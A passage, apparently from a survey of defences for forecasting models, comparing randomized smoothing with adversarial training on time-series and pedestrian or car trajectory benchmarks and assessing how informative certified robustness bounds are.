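Smoothing itself made almost no difference, with or without an attack. Compared with adversarial training, the smoothed model was more accurate on clean Traffic and Wiki data but had about twice the error under attack. On Taxi, adversarial training was better both with and without an attack. The smoothed model did better against weaker attacks. When the attacker could alter only one series, the smoothed model's loss on Wiki was 0.069, compared with 0.168 for adversarial training. The error margins are wide in all these tests.

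More noise produced the expected trade-off on Electricity. Raising it from 10% to 30% of each reading increased the loss on clean data from 0.218 to 0.305, which is worse than with no defence, but reduced the loss under attack from 0.833 to 0.734.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an attack of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ changes the probability that the forecasts fall below any given values by at most √d · ‖δ‖/σ, where d is the number of series. With ten series, this bound exceeds 100% once the attack is larger than about a third of σ. Their attacks can change a single reading by at least five times σ, so the bound is uninformative in these experiments. The theorem also assumes the same noise level for every reading, whereas they scaled the noise to each value.

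No such comparison is possible yet for trajectories, because the attack budgets differ too much. Smoothing added 1% to 6% to pedestrian forecasters' clean error, and RobustTraj added 3% to AgentFormer's. But RobustTraj's smaller budget lets an attacker move each of a car's four past positions by half a metre, which is an ℓ2 size of 1 metre and ten times what Bahari and colleagues allow. Keeping the same percentiles with that budget would take noise of at least 0.8 metres, more than a pedestrian usually walks between two observations. TrajRS certifies radii as large as that budget for some forecasters, but its guarantee is much weaker, covering only that most noisy forecasts stay within a few metres of the truth.
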